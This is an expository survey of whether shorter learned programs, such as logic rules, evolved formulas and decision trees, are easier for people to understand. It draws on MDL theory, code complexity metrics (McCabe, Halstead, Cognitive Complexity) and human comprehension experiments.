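# Compact Learned Programs: Are Smaller Programs Easier for People to Understand?

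## What is a learned program, and why might a small one be easier to understand?

A learned program is a symbolic program, such as a set of logical rules, a formula or a Python function, that a search or learning algorithm wrote rather than a person. Program learning produces text, whereas most machine learning today produces a neural network, a large table of numbers that individually mean little to a reader. Researchers often call learned programs interpretable, and often give their shortness as the reason.

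Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, give a small example. The learner receives three words paired with their last letters (machine and e, learning and g, algorithm and m) and three ready-made relations on lists: `empty(A)` is true when A is an empty list, `head(A,B)` when B is the first element of A, and `tail(A,B)` when B is what remains of A without its first element. From these it could produce a program of two rules. One covers lists with a single element:

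```
last(A,B) :- head(A,B), tail(A,C), empty(C).
```

The part before `:-` is true whenever everything after it is true, and a comma means "and". So B is the last element of A if B comes first in A and nothing follows it. The other rule covers longer lists, by dropping the first element and applying the definition again to the rest:

```
last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), last(C,B).
```

A reader might use these rules to predict the output for a new word. For "cat", they would drop the c, then the a, and get t. Explaining what the program is for takes more than tracing, because only the name `last` reveals the purpose, and a learner could just as well have called the relation `p`. A reader might also want to find the program's faults. If the single-element rule lost its conditions on `tail` and `empty`, the program would be shorter and all three training examples would still come out true. But it would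 now test whether a letter occurs anywhere in the word, so the claim that "machine" ends in m, or in h, would also come out true. Someone who checked the program only against the three examples would not notice the error.

### Where learned programs come from

The rules above belong to inductive logic programming (ILP). An ILP system takes background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples, and searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. The space of possible programs is infinite, so the designer restricts it, for instance by limiting which relations and how many variables a rule may contain. People therefore supply most of the vocabulary in the learned program. In drug design, the ILP system Golem produced a rule for when one compound is more active than another, based on substituents,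 flexibility and polarisability. A chemist can make some sense of this rule, but most other people can follow only its grammar. Cropper and Dumančić argue that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language, but this argument addresses only the notation, not the vocabulary.

Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs and scores each one on the task. It then builds the next generation by copying the better programs with random changes and swapping pieces between them. Evolved programs tend to accumulate code that adds nothing to their behaviour, known as bloat, unless the designer penalises length. Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits numerical data, often uses genetic programming, with each formula stored as a tree of operations, variables and constants. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of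 models that count as interpretable by design, describes symbolic regression as a search for formulas simple enough for people to inspect directly.

Other systems search in a domain-specific language, a small programming language built for one kind of task. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the language of Karel, a simulated agent that moves around a grid with walls and markers. The language has five actions, five perceptions, loops and conditionals. They generated 50,000 random programs, with an average length of 17.9 tokens and a maximum of 44, and trained a neural network to place programs with similar behaviour close together in a continuous space. To solve a task, their method samples points in that space, decodes each into a program, runs it, and shifts the sampling towards the programs that earned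 the most reward. They also had to deal with program aliasing, their term for different programs that behave identically. For example, an instruction to repeat a move twice does the same thing as two moves written out, so programs of different sizes can produce the same behaviour.

In language-model search, a large language model writes candidate programs, usually in a general-purpose language such as Python, and a separate evaluator runs and scores them. The model then uses the best ones to write new candidates. Nobody has to design a small language first. The model also reproduces features of human code, such as descriptive variable names and comments, which can make a program more pleasant to read without making its algorithm easier to understand.

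Researchers can also extract a program from a network that has already learned the task. Trivedi and colleagues review several examples. Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that played Pong, Inala and colleagues fitted state machines to a teacher policy, and Verma and colleagues distilled networks into programs built on fixed templates. The chosen form limits what the program can express. A plain decision tree, for example, cannot contain a loop. Extracted programs also vary in faithfulness, meaning how closely they match the network's behaviour, so a person can understand one completely and still be wrong about the network.

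### Three reasons to want a short program

Designers of these systems mostly push towards short programs, and they have at least three reasons, which are easy to run together.

One reason to look for small programs is that the search takes less time. A language with 20 tokens has 3.2 million sequences of five tokens and about ten trillion of ten. Most are ungrammatical, but the number of valid programs still grows exponentially with length, so a learner that tries short programs first will finish much sooner if a short solution exists. *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) describes how the ILP system Popper looks for small programs that each cover some of the examples and then combines them. This saves computer time whether or not anyone reads the result.

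Another is the hope that short programs make better predictions on new data. This is a different matter from search, as *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out for symbolic regression: a theorem about how well a fixed class of formulas generalises leaves open how to find a good formula within the class. The usual formal statement of the hope is the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It treats a hypothesis as a means of compressing the data, and prefers the hypothesis h that minimises

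L(h) + L(E|h),

where L(h) is the length of the hypothesis and L(E|h) is the length of the examples E when h is used to encode them. (The ideal limit of this idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.) In practice an ILP system may simply add the program's size to its number of false positives and false negatives, as *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (2025) does. A program that memorises noise then pays for it in length. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes the typical symptom, extra clauses whose only work is to cover mislabelled examples.

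The `last` program has size 7, counting each rule head and each condition as one. It makes no errors, so this sum is also 7. The empty program, which accepts nothing, has size 0 but misses all three positive examples, so its sum is 3. The empty program therefore scores better than the correct one, which has the lower sum only when there are at least eight positive examples. Hocquette and Cropper found the same weakness at scale. MDL performs poorly when there are few positive examples, because no hypothesis compresses them.

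Their study is the most direct test of whether smaller logic programs generalise better. They extended Popper to find provably optimal programs under seven cost functions, then compared the programs' errors on unseen examples across more than 20 domains and 1,000 tasks, including game playing and image reasoning. No cost function was always best. Minimising training error and minimising description length did best overall, while minimising size reduced errors in some cases and increased them in others. They also cite Murphy and Pazzani, who found that among decision trees consistent with the training data, slightly larger ones often predicted better than the smallest.

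*Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) proves that a learner overfits if it always returns the shortest program that fits its data exactly, including the noise. The overfitting is "tempered", meaning that the error stays above the best achievable but below that of random guessing. Length can also be measured in different ways. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) replaces the sum of program size and errors with an exact message length, and reports better results when learning from unbalanced examples.

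None of this evidence involves a reader. The remaining reason to prefer short programs, that they are easier to understand, needs its own evidence and would still apply even if short programs predicted worse. Hocquette and Cropper follow Pedro Domingos in distinguishing two versions of Occam's razor. Under the first, if two hypotheses generalise equally well, we should choose the simpler one because simplicity is desirable in itself. Under the second, if two hypotheses fit the training data equally well, we should choose the simpler one because it will probably generalise better. They describe the first as widely accepted and the second as generally incorrect. Domingos regarded the first as essentially a preference for models that people can comprehend. If so, it rests on the assumption that simpler models are easier to comprehend, however simplicity is measured, and only experiments with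 people can establish that.

People can also aim for short programs without considering whether anyone will understand them. *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming* describes a public challenge to find Prolog programs of low "size-complexity" for classifying trains. Turney won a prize in it by treating the task as cost-sensitive classification. Such a contest gives entrants an incentive to save a symbol even if it makes the program less clear.

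### What understanding a program might mean

"Interpretable" can mean several things. The most modest is readability, which is how easy a program's text is to take in, whether or not the reader understands what the program does. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) supplied two more terms that have become standard.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and, in reasonable time, work through every step that leads to the output. The case for small programs is strongest here, because a person can hold only so much in view. For the same reason, Lipton denies that rules, decision trees or linear models are intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that simulatability may come in two kinds, one that depends on the total size of the model and one that depends on the computation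 behind each prediction. Counting the length of a program's text doesn't measure the second kind. A full binary decision tree ten levels deep has over a thousand internal nodes, but any one prediction takes only ten tests. A recursive program can have little text but take many steps. The `last` program has two rules, but a person who traces it on "algorithm" must apply them nine times in all, and more often on a longer list.

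A model is decomposable if a person can grasp the meaning of each input, parameter and calculation. This depends more on vocabulary than on length, so even a three-line program is not decomposable if its variables are anonymous. Lipton warns that apparent meanings can also mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk in a linear model may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

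Researchers sometimes try to make models simulatable by constraining how they are built. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does this for standard decision trees by capping their depth. A cap guarantees a smaller tree, but researchers still have to test whether people can compute its outputs correctly.

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, listed intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning, beyond more accurate or cheaper information. In 1988 he turned this aim into three criteria. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied the data alone. A system that prints the `last` program meets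 the strong criterion by doing so. Claims that learned programs are interpretable often rest only on meeting this criterion, but users need something closer to the ultra-strong one.

To check the ultra-strong criterion, one needs a measure of understanding. Stephen Muggleton and co-authors provided one in 2018, in work that Cropper and Dumančić cite as an evaluation of the criterion. Three of their definitions matter here, for a program P and a population of people S:

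- Comprehensibility, C(S,P), is the average accuracy of people from S in classifying new, randomly drawn cases with P, once they have studied it briefly and can no longer see it.
- Inspection time, T(S,P), is how long they study P, on average, before they apply it.
- Textual complexity, Sz(P), is the number of times that predicate symbols, function symbols and variables occur in P.

Testing the ultra-strong criterion then means comparing the accuracy of people who studied only the examples with that of people who studied the program learned from them. The `last` program has a textual complexity of 20, with 11 symbols in the single-element rule and 9 in the recursive one. Other ways of counting give the same program a size of 7 or 2.

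Comprehensibility (C) and inspection time (T) depend on who is reading (S), while program size (Sz) does not. A Prolog programmer and a novice may understand the same 20 symbols very differently, so size could track comprehensibility at most within a given readership. Muggleton and co-authors hypothesized that comprehensibility falls as size grows, and tested this on students. Their C measures how well people predict a program's output, so a person who applies the rules mechanically can score full marks without realizing that the program finds the last element of a list.

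### Ways of measuring it

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard protocol for measuring simulatability or decomposability, and that experimenters have measured them in different ways.

The easiest way to measure how well people understand a program is to ask them how clear they find it. But these ratings only measure their impression, so someone who has confidently misread the program may still rate it as clear.

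Asking a person for the program's output on a given input matches the meaning of simulatability most closely. For a numerical model, the experimenter can also measure how far the person's estimate is from the true value. But the results depend heavily on which inputs are chosen. A person who mistakes the faulty, shortened `last` program for the correct one will still answer correctly when asked whether "machine" ends in e. Only a question about another letter in the word would reveal the mistake.

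Multiple-choice questions are easier to score. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability* used them for questions about a formula's output, and tested decomposability with questions about how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time on average, and a person can sometimes rule out options by their sign or rough size without working through the formula.

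Repair is more demanding. Trivedi and colleagues had people edit synthesised programs to improve the agent's performance, which tests more directly whether a reader can find what is wrong. But if participants can run the program after each change, some will succeed by trial and error. Others may see the fault but not know the language well enough to fix it.

Time is the hardest of these measures to interpret alone. A short inspection may mean that the person understood the program immediately or that they gave up, so experimenters also need to measure accuracy. To test whether people know what a program is for, experimenters have to ask them to name or describe it, then decide which descriptions to accept.

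## Do code metrics predict how well people understand code?

Experiments with readers are slow, so researchers who call one program simpler than another usually compute a number from the program's text. A complexity metric is such a number, meant to indicate how hard code is to understand or maintain. Software engineers have proposed these metrics since the 1970s, and automatic code checkers report them to programmers. Researchers have tested how well the metrics predict people's understanding, mostly using Java code written by other people. Learned programs differ from that code in many ways, but if a metric fails on ordinary code, there is little reason to trust it as evidence that a learned program is interpretable.

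### What the metrics count

The simplest metric is the number of lines of code, usually without blank lines and comments. It depends on layout, because a programmer can often put two statements on one line, so some tools count statements instead. Another option is to count the nodes of the syntax tree, which a parser builds from the text and in which each statement or operation branches into its parts. This count doesn't change with layout or the length of names.

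Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, from 1976, measures branching. It treats a program as a graph whose nodes are blocks of code that run straight through and whose edges are the possible jumps between blocks. Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023), in *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability. A Study of Complexity Metrics*, give the formula as

complexity = edges − nodes + strongly connected components.

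For a single function, the last term is 1 if the graph includes an extra edge from the exit back to the entry. In ordinary code, the result is one more than the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops. SonarQube, a popular code checker, warns by default about any method that scores above 10.

Maurice Halstead's metrics, from 1977, count symbols. Operators are the symbols that do something, such as `+` or `return`, and operands are the variables and constants they act on. Write η₁ and η₂ for the numbers of distinct operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ for their total occurrences. Then

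volume = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂),

difficulty = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂),

effort = difficulty × volume.

Volume is the number of bits needed to write the program if each symbol is chosen from the program's own vocabulary, so it is a rough measure of description length. Difficulty rises as a program uses more distinct operators and reuses its operands more. Halstead proposed dividing effort by 18 to estimate the seconds of mental work a program takes. Some researchers now use Halstead effort to choose among programs found by a language-model search.

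The company SonarSource designed its Cognitive Complexity metric to measure understandability. It has three rules: ignore shorthand that makes code more compact, add one for each break in the linear flow (a loop, a conditional, a recursive call), and add more when one break is nested inside another. *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023) illustrates the last rule with an `if` that contains a `for` that contains a `while`. They score 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. If they came one after another, the total would be 3, whereas McCabe's metric gives 4 for both arrangements.

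### Two ways to count the 1s

The number 12 is 1100 in binary, so it contains two 1s. Here are two Python functions that count the 1s in a non-negative whole number. One uses a well-known bit trick:

```
def trick(n):
    count = 0
    while n:
        n &= n - 1
        count += 1
    return count
```

The other looks at the binary digits one by one:

```
def digits(n):
    count = 0
    for digit in bin(n):
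        if digit == "1":
            count += 1
    return count
```

In `trick`, the loop runs until n is zero, and the line `n &= n - 1` keeps only the 1s that n and n − 1 have in the same positions. In `digits`, `bin(n)` writes n in binary as text. For 12 it gives "0b1100", where "0b" is only a prefix.

Under McCabe's metric, `trick` has five edges, including the one from exit to entry, and four blocks (set-up, loop test, loop body, return), so it scores 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. `digits` has seven edges and five blocks, so it scores 3. Under Cognitive Complexity, `trick` scores 1 for its loop, and `digits` scores 3, with 1 for its loop and 2 for the `if` inside it.

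Halstead didn't fully specify what counts as an operator. Here, keywords, function calls, assignments, arithmetic and comparisons are operators, `for ... in` is a single operator, and the header line and punctuation don't count. `trick` then has six operators, each used once, and four operands used nine times in all, so its volume is 15 × log₂10. `digits` has seven operators, each used once, and six operands used nine times in all, so its volume is 16 × log₂13. The number of syntax-tree nodes follows the same convention but adds two, for the function and its parameter.

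| Metric | `trick` | `digits` |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 6 | 6 |
| Syntax-tree nodes | 17 | 18 |
| McCabe's cyclomatic complexity | 2 | 3 |
| Cognitive Complexity | 1 | 3 |
| Halstead volume | 49.8 | 59.2 |
| Halstead difficulty | 6.75 | 5.25 |
| Halstead effort | 336 | 311 |

`trick` scores as simpler than `digits` on nodes, branching, nesting and volume, but most readers would probably find `digits` simpler. `digits` follows the definition of the task almost word for word. `trick` depends on a fact that the code doesn't state: subtracting 1 from a binary number turns its lowest 1 into a 0 and any 0s after it into 1s, and leaves the higher digits unchanged. The line therefore removes exactly one 1 each time it runs. For 12, 1100 AND 1011 gives 1000, then 1000 AND 0111 gives 0000, so the count is 2.

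A person can carry out those steps without seeing why they work. On 12, `trick` takes fewer steps than `digits`, since it runs two rounds while `digits` examines six characters. So readers might do well with `trick` on a test of simulatability but badly when they have to explain it. But a programmer who has met the idiom before will recognise it at a glance.

Halstead's difficulty and effort do rate `trick` higher than `digits`, but because it uses fewer distinct operands and repeats them more, which is unrelated to binary subtraction. The effort ranking also depends on how operators are counted. If `for` and `in` count as two operators, the effort of `digits` rises from 311 to 388, which is higher than that of `trick`.

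### What happens when people read the code

Experiments are needed to find out how often a metric goes wrong, because a single example shows only that it can. Most of these experiments report a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ, which is the share of program pairs that the metric and the readers' results put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.16 means that they agree on 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

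Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) examined the widest range of metrics in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. From ten Java systems, they selected 50 methods of roughly 30 to 70 lines each, chosen to cover as wide a spread of metric values as possible. Their 63 participants included 13 professional developers, and most of the others were bachelor's students. Each participant tried to understand up to eight methods, with free use of the web, and then either claimed to understand the method or gave up. After a claim, the method disappeared and the participant answered one question each about the meaning of a name, a call to another part of the same system, and an external component. This gave 444 evaluations.

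The researchers started with 121 metrics, covering the code, its documentation and the reader's experience, and kept 73 after removing near-duplicates. Of these, 51 had no correlation above 0.1 in size with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlations were 0.16 in size, and one was in an unexpected direction, with participants doing slightly worse on methods whose blocks shared more vocabulary. Only one metric correlated with time, at 0.11. Years of Java experience correlated with correct answers at 0.13, about as strongly as the best code metrics.

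Participants claimed to understand about 69% of the methods. In about 20% of all evaluations, they claimed to understand the method but answered at most one of the three questions correctly, so nearly three in ten claims were mistaken.

The result is weaker evidence against program size than it first appears. The researchers deliberately left out very short and very long methods, so their data can't show whether people understand a five-line method better than a five-hundred-line one. The questions were also largely about names and components, and the number of branches in a method has little bearing on whether someone knows what a database library does. Finally, the researchers correlated the metrics with individual evaluations, and different people's scores on the same method varied slightly more than one person's scores on different methods. That much personal variation would weaken the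 correlation for any metric based only on the code.

In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) reduced this noise by averaging over readers before computing correlations. They pooled ten earlier experiments, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets, and calculated each snippet's Cognitive Complexity. The correlations below are Pearson correlations, which are typically larger than Kendall's τ for the same data.

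| What the experiments measured | Studies | Snippets | Average correlation with Cognitive Complexity | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

People took longer over code with higher Cognitive Complexity and rated it as harder, but they made hardly any more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that participants made up for difficult code by spending more time on it. If so, experiments with no time limit would miss differences in difficulty if they measured only accuracy. But in some of the pooled experiments, people were more accurate on the code that scored as more complex, so the average for correct answers hides a good deal of variation between experiments.

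How well metrics predict understanding also depends on the kind of question. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe Kasto and Whalley's analysis of a final exam taken by 93 students in a first Java course. McCabe's metric and the depth of nesting correlated significantly with marks on questions that asked students to trace the output by hand, but no metric did on questions that asked them to explain in plain English what the code was for. The programs were small and the sample was narrow, but the exam is one of the few tests that separate predicting a program's output from explaining its purpose.

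### Size and the brain scanner

*Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, by Peitek, Apel and colleagues, also tested whether people could correctly predict what programs do. Nineteen students, each lying in a brain scanner, had up to 60 seconds per program to work out what 16 Java programs would print. The programs had at most 30 lines, and the researchers removed context so that the students had to work from the code itself. The students were right 72% of the time and took an average of 32 seconds per program.

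Here, the share of correct answers across the 16 programs correlated at −0.46 with the number of lines, −0.45 with a Halstead measure, and only −0.09 with McCabe's metric. This is fairly good evidence that people simulate shorter programs more accurately, at least when they have a minute and the programs are all small.

Even so, length left a lot unexplained. Six of the programs had 17 lines, but the share of correct answers on them ranged from 47%, for one that averages an array, to 100%, for one called "hurricane check". The array program had the lowest McCabe score in the set, 3, and the hurricane program had one of the highest, 7. McCabe's metric counts all the paths through a program, but Peitek and colleagues point out that a participant could ignore the remaining conditions in the hurricane program after finding the one that applied.

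The study also included DepDegree, a metric of data flow. For each statement, it counts the earlier assignments that could have supplied the values the statement uses. In `trick`, the loop test, the two lines in the loop and the `return` each use a value that could come either from before the loop or from the previous round, so `trick` scores 8. `digits` scores 6, because `n` never changes and `digit` is always set in the same place. On this example, DepDegree ranks the two programs as a reader would. In the scanner study, it correlated with correct answers at −0.41, and with activity in areas that researchers associate with attention, working memory and integrating information.

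The default mode network is a set of brain areas that are active when the mind wanders and less active when a person concentrates. Its activity tended to drop more for programs with more lines or higher Halstead scores. Peitek and colleagues think that people may use the amount of text to judge how much work is coming, before they have understood any of it. This is a guess, and 16 programs are too few to settle it, but it is one possible reason why short programs might look easier to understand than they are.

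After the scan, participants sorted the programs by complexity. Their ordering correlated with the share of correct answers at −0.77, a far stronger correlation than any of the four main metrics achieved. It correlated with length at only 0.16. So people can be good judges of difficulty once they have tried to work out the output. In Scalabrino and colleagues' study, where people often overestimated their understanding of Java methods, they gave their judgements before any test.

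Experiments that vary the syntax but keep the task similar can show which constructs slow people down. Shulamyt Ajami, Yonatan Woodbridge and Dror Feitelson timed more than 200 professional programmers working out the results of 40 short JavaScript snippets. The `for` loops were harder than the `if` statements, and nested structures were harder than flat ones. McCabe's metric counts a loop and an `if` equally and ignores nesting. Cognitive Complexity accounts for nesting but also counts a loop and an `if` equally. In the scanner study, it correlated only weakly with brain activity, though better than McCabe's metric did.

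### Are the other metrics just measuring size?

Longer functions tend to have more branches, names and nesting, so any metric that adds these up will tend to rise with length. Such a metric may correlate with difficulty only because length does. Some formulas include size directly, such as the Maintainability Index, which many tools report. It combines McCabe's metric with the logarithms of Halstead volume and the number of lines.

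Esposito and colleagues asked 216 developers with one to four years' experience to rate how easy 12 Java classes were to understand. One class was an extreme case, with a McCabe score of 110 and a Cognitive Complexity of 0. Each method starts with a McCabe score of 1, so a class that never branches can reach 110 only by having many methods. This class's McCabe score was therefore a count of its methods, which is a measure of size.

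Across 604,000 methods from open-source projects in five programming languages, the number of lines also correlates strongly with the metrics that comprehension studies have used. This may help explain why those studies contradict each other. Using methods of similar length removes most of what the metrics have in common, so a metric can fail to predict comprehension in such an experiment yet predict it in one where lengths vary widely. The correlations were measured on code alone, without testing readers, so they don't show that length makes code hard to understand.

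One can estimate how much of a correlation is due to length with a partial correlation. If a metric correlates with correct answers at a, length correlates with correct answers at b, and the metric correlates with length at c, then the correlation that remains with length held constant is

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

In the brain-scanner study, length correlated with McCabe's metric at 0.57, with DepDegree at 0.59 and with the Halstead measure at 0.32. Putting Peitek and colleagues' figures into the formula gives the last column below.

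| Metric | Correlation with correct answers | The same with length held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.46 | not applicable |
| Halstead measure | −0.45 | −0.36 |
| DepDegree | −0.41 | −0.19 |
| McCabe's cyclomatic complexity | −0.09 | +0.24 |

Controlling for length removes more than half of DepDegree's correlation but leaves most of the Halstead measure's. The variety and repetition of symbols may therefore make a program harder to understand beyond the effect of its number of lines. The positive value for McCabe's metric would mean that people did better on programs with more branches than on other programs of the same length. With only 16 programs, all these values are very uncertain, and the McCabe result is not a good reason to add branches to code. The values do show how much an apparent effect of complexity can change after controlling for length.

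This problem affects time even more, because longer code takes longer to read even if every line is easy. Part of the 0.54 correlation between Cognitive Complexity and time could therefore reflect the code's length rather than its difficulty. Esposito and colleagues note that the meta-analysis didn't compare Cognitive Complexity with other metrics, so it can't show that counting nested branches is any better than counting lines.

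Lavazza and colleagues made such a comparison by giving three master's students faulty methods from two open-source Java libraries, 32 methods in all, and timing how long they took to find and repair each fault. The repairs were trivial, so nearly all the time went into understanding the code. Models that predicted the time from one or two metrics were wrong by about 30% on average, and Cognitive Complexity brought no substantial improvement over the older metrics. The task is unusually realistic, but three students are too few to show how programmers in general would do.

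Results for ratings are similar. In Esposito and colleagues' study, ratings of ease correlated with McCabe's metric at −0.38 and with Cognitive Complexity at −0.33, so the metric designed for understandability did slightly worse. Classes with low scores on both were mostly easy to understand, while opinions about those with high scores varied widely. *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, a study that recorded brain activity, reports that both metrics differ considerably from programmers' own sense of complexity and often don't increase when programmers find code more complex.

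When one learned program is shorter than another, a lower Halstead or McCabe score adds little evidence that it is easier to understand. To show that these scores measure more than length, researchers would need to compare programs of similar length.

### Newer ways to predict difficulty

Perhaps the metrics fail because the number of questions a person answers correctly depends on that person's skill, mood and knowledge as well as on the difficulty of the code. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, trained models for the simpler task of predicting which of two snippets people will find easier to understand. They used Scalabrino and colleagues' 50 methods and another 100 short Java snippets that students had rated for readability, with about 12,500 human measurements in total.

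The researchers compared each model with simple forms of guessing, such as always giving the most common answer. Models that tried to predict the measurements themselves improved on guessing by at most 33.4% and often did worse. Models that compared two snippets improved on guessing by an average of 137.8% when they predicted the average reader's result, and 74.7% when they predicted an individual's. These gains are over two different baselines, so we can't tell from them how often the models picked the right snippet. Nearly all the measurements (12,100) were readability ratings, and the researchers left out time because it varied too much.

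The approach still suits learned programs well, because a designer who has two programs with the same behaviour only needs to know which one to give to people. But a model that can compare two different methods from open-source software may not be able to compare two versions of the same function, such as `trick` and `digits`, because the differences are smaller.

Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, return to predicting a score for each piece of code, but with new things to count. Their model is an ordinary linear regression with 11 features. Four are traditional, such as the length of the longest line and the number of operators per line. Two measure how far the names and operations in a program fall into a few related groups. The other five use a language model to measure surprisal, which for a token t is

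−log₂ p(t | everything before it),

where p is the probability that the language model gives to the token. Familiar code has low surprisal, while an odd constant or a misleading name has high surprisal. Wang and Barr measure it separately for names, constants and assigned values, because a single average over the whole program can hide one baffling line.

Their opening example shows why counts alone are not enough. It is a compact function that finds the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden in a string of characters. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, but four older readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles for readability among the code they had scored.

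Across six data sets with 1,100 rated samples, the new model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings when the researchers trained it on five sets and tested it on the sixth. Using the number of statements alone gave 0.36, and people rated longer code as less readable in every set. So size predicts ratings to some extent, but counting other things predicts them better. The new model's lead over earlier work is less impressive without the researchers' own set of 17 programs, which they also used in development. Its average on the other five sets is 0.59, compared with 0.53 for an older model by Posnett and co-authors that uses only lines of code, Halstead volume and a measure of how varied the symbols are.

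Asking a language model to rate code gave less consistent results. Ratings by GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, had correlations with people's ratings that ranged from 0.21 to 0.76, depending on the data set. This range is a reason for caution when researchers use language-model scores as evidence that control programs are readable.

All these data sets record readability rather than understanding. Surprisal is also an imperfect guide to what needs explaining, because it can be low for code that a reader finds unfamiliar. A language model has probably seen the standard idiom `n &= n - 1` many times, so the line's surprisal may well be low, but a reader who hasn't seen it would still need to work out why it erases a single 1.

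### When people can see the score

A metric can also affect the judgements that researchers use to test it. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2021), a randomised, double-blind experiment, Marvin Wyrich and co-authors showed developers a supposed comprehensibility score next to the code. The score strongly affected how comprehensible the developers rated the code, but had no detectable effect on how quickly or correctly they answered questions about it. The effect on ratings is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

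Esposito and colleagues hid the metric values from their participants to avoid influencing them. Researchers who ask people to rate learned programs should also hide program size and avoid calling a program "simple" or "interpretable". Otherwise participants may give a high rating only because of what they were told. Asking them what the program does would be a safer test.

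## Are smaller rule sets and decision trees easier to follow?

Rule sets and decision trees are among the simplest learned programs. They have no loops, and no variable changes value while a person works through them. Researchers can measure their size by counting rules, conditions or branches. If being smaller makes any kind of program easier to understand, it should do so for rule sets and decision trees.

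### The shortest formula for a concept

The best-known evidence for a link between length and difficulty comes from a psychology experiment in which people learned categories from examples. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, studied Boolean concepts, which are categories that depend only on yes-or-no features. He used each concept's Boolean complexity to predict how hard it would be to learn. Boolean complexity is the length of the shortest formula that picks out the concept's members using only "and", "or" and "not", where length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature, negated or not.

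Suppose everything is either round or angular, and either light or dark. The formula "round and light, or round and dark" has four feature words, but it means the same as "round", so the concept has a complexity of 1. "Round and light, or angular and dark" also has four, but no shorter formula describes the same things, so its complexity is 4.

Feldman's participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. For each "species", they spent 10 to 20 seconds studying a screen that showed all the members and non-members. They then saw the same drawings one at a time and said which ones belonged. Feldman tested 41 types of concept, nearly all of them in two versions, with either the smaller or the larger group as the species.

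Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose, and people did better when the species was the smaller group. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Feldman concluded that people learn a concept better the more they can compress it. *The language of geometry* later found a similar pattern for spatial sequences. The length of the shortest expression that could generate a sequence was an excellent predictor of how many errors educated adults made with it.

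Critics have objected to the way Feldman measured length. Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so he used approximate methods, and some of his formulas were longer than necessary. One of his concepts, put in terms of size, shading and shape, has these four members:

- small, light and round
- small, light and angular
- small, dark and angular
- large, light and round

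Feldman's formula for this concept amounts to "small and not both dark and round, or large and light and round", which uses six feature words. A shorter formula, "round and light, or angular and small", describes the same four amoebas with four.

This matters because the concept is one of the six classic types that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied in 1961. People find type I easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman's lengths matched this order exactly, which was one of the most impressive parts of his result. *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013) gives the corrected lengths.

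| Type of concept | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman's length | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Corrected length | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The corrected lengths are the same for types II and III, but people find type III harder. The lengths also differ among types III, IV and V, which people find about equally hard. Vigo, in *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts*, also found that properly shortened formulas don't predict the order of difficulty.

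Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also question the choice of "and", "or" and "not". If the language includes "or else", meaning one or the other but not both, type VI needs only three mentions of features, while the type III concept above still needs four. The hardest concept then has a shorter formula than one people learn more easily. Learned programs have the same problem, because a program's length depends on what its domain-specific language provides.

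People don't seem to think in the shortest possible formulas either. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe another experiment, in which participants learned which settings of three switches turned on a light, then put the rule into their own words. Only 2% of their descriptions were the shortest possible Boolean formulas. Many used ideas that Feldman's language lacks, such as two switches being "in the same position" or the number of switches turned to the right.

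Goodwin and Johnson-Laird propose that difficulty depends on how many separate possibilities a person has to keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. The type III concept above has two: round and light (any size), and angular and small (any shading). This count explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, compared with about 50% for Feldman's two factors. Nearly 20 percentage points of that 50% came from whether the species was the smaller group. The number of possibilities is also a kind of size, so the critics mostly dispute which size to count, not whether more complex concepts are harder to learn.

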